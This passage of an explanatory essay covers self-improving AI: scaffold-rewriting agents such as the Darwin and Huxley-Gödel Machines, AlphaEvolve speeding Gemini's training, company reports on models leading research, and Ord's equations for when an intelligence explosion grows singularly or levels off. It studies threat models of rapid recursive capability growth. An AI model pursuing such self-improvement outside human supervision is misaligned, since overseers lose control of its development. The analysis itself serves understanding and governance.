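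The Huxley-Gödel Machine's results also show the value of a better model. Its agents were tested on the tasks in another benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, that it had not used during its search. Rewriting raised a GPT-5 mini agent's score from 34.8 to 40.1 per cent, and switching the rewritten agent to the larger GPT-5 raised it to 48.8 per cent. With GPT-5 mini, a leading scaffold designed by people scored 39.6 per cent, solving one task fewer than the rewritten agent.

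The "self" in these systems is often several models. In the Huxley-Gödel Machine's SWE-bench experiments, GPT-5 rewrote the agents and GPT-5 mini did the tasks. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot run, o1 proposed changes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made them, and the agents used o3-mini.

All of this is consistent with the argument that a fixed interpreter can run a program that rewrites itself. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine in similar terms, with the agents and archive as changing data and the language model and tests as outside resources. A fixed program ran the whole search, and self-rewriting helped it find better agents within its budget.

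### Improving the model and the hardware

Rewriting a scaffold does not change the language model, which is the most expensive part of the system. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, can improve parts of the process that produces Gemini, the language model it uses. People choose a piece of code and write a program that scores it. Gemini proposes changes to the code, and an evolutionary search builds on the versions that score well, while the scoring program stays fixed.

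By Google DeepMind's own account, AlphaEvolve made an important calculation in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster, which reduced total training time by 1 per cent. It also simplified a circuit for one of Google's future AI chips. AlphaEvolve has therefore helped to build its successors, but the saving in training time was small.

AI companies also use their models more widely in research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and people supervised the work. The company found no sustained twofold acceleration. Progress need not increase as much as the share of work a model leads, since other steps may still take as long as before.

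OpenAI said the same month, in "Research acceleration", that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the research priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human help. At both companies, people and models develop better successors together, and no program rewrites itself without human involvement.

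### How fast the rounds can go

If each system helps to build a better one, progress could accelerate, as Good argued in 1965. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines how fast this could happen, starting with an equation that economists often use:

$$\dot A=kA^r$$

Here $A$ is a system's capability, $\dot A$ is its rate of increase, and $k$ is a constant. If $r=1$, capability grows exponentially. If $r>1$, it reaches infinity by a particular date, which Ord calls singular growth. He doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become literally infinite, but the equation could still describe part of a very rapid rise.

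In one version of the model, $A$ is computational efficiency, so doubling it lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Twice as many researchers usually make less than twice as much progress, because some duplicate each other's work. New ideas also become harder to find. With both effects, $r=1+\lambda-\beta$, where $\lambda$ measures how much extra researchers help and $\beta$ measures how much harder new ideas become. If $\lambda=0.5$ and $\beta=0.3$, $r$ is 1.2 and growth is singular. If $\beta$ is 0.7 instead, $r$ is 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential.

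This equation treats progress as continuous, but a new system has to exist before it can help to build the next. Ord therefore divides progress into rounds:

$$A_{n+1}=A_n+f(A_n)$$

The function $f$ gives the improvement in each round. Round $n$ takes a time $T_n$, called the generation time. Ord proves that growth is singular if and only if

$$\sum_n T_n<\infty\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_n(A_{n+1}-A_n)=\infty$$

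For growth to be singular, infinitely many rounds must fit into a finite time, and their improvements must add up without limit. If every round takes a year, growth cannot be singular, however large the improvements are. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years, and even the same small improvement in every round would make growth singular.

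In practice, there is probably a minimum generation time. If it were a week, the halving would stop after six rounds, and each later round would take a week. If each round added the same percentage, growth would then be exponential, perhaps very fast, but its percentage rate would no longer rise.

The Darwin Gödel Machine produced two agents at a time on SWE-bench and took about eight hours per pair on average. Better agents would not necessarily shorten these rounds, because each new agent must still be tested on programming tasks. Designing chips or training models takes much longer. Ord thinks short loops such as scaffold design would soon run out of improvements if the rest of the system stayed the same. He thinks it very unlikely that a fixed model could improve without limit by repeatedly redesigning its own scaffold. This is his judgement and does not follow from his theorem, but it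 fits the systems that keep their language model frozen.

### Why progress may level off early

Ord represents a limit on capability by subtracting a second function:

$$\dot A=f(A)-g(A)$$

At first $g$ is tiny and growth looks unlimited. As capability rises, $g$ increases until it equals $f$, and progress stops. This could happen because few improvements remain, or because the system has become too complicated to improve further.

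Hutter's upper bound on intelligence is one possible limit, but others may be far lower. The best possible silicon chip could fall well short of what physics allows, and the best neural network could fall well short of the best algorithm. Training data may lack information that a system needs. A weakness in the initial system could also stop progress earlier. Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at different levels, and neither would have to come close to perfect reasoning.

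Measurements may not reveal such a limit in advance. As with Hutter's two scales for chess programs, one measure can grow without limit while another approaches a maximum. For example, a system's average time between failures can grow towards infinity as its success rate approaches 100 per cent, and the system may still be unable to do other kinds of work. Accelerating growth also does not establish that capability will become infinite at some finite date. If capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after, and the pattern continued, capability would still be finite on every future date.

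A low limit would not make the process slow or safe. If AI made research ten times faster without further acceleration, a decade of progress would take one year. Because much depends on how long each round takes, Ord suggests governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for training new models.
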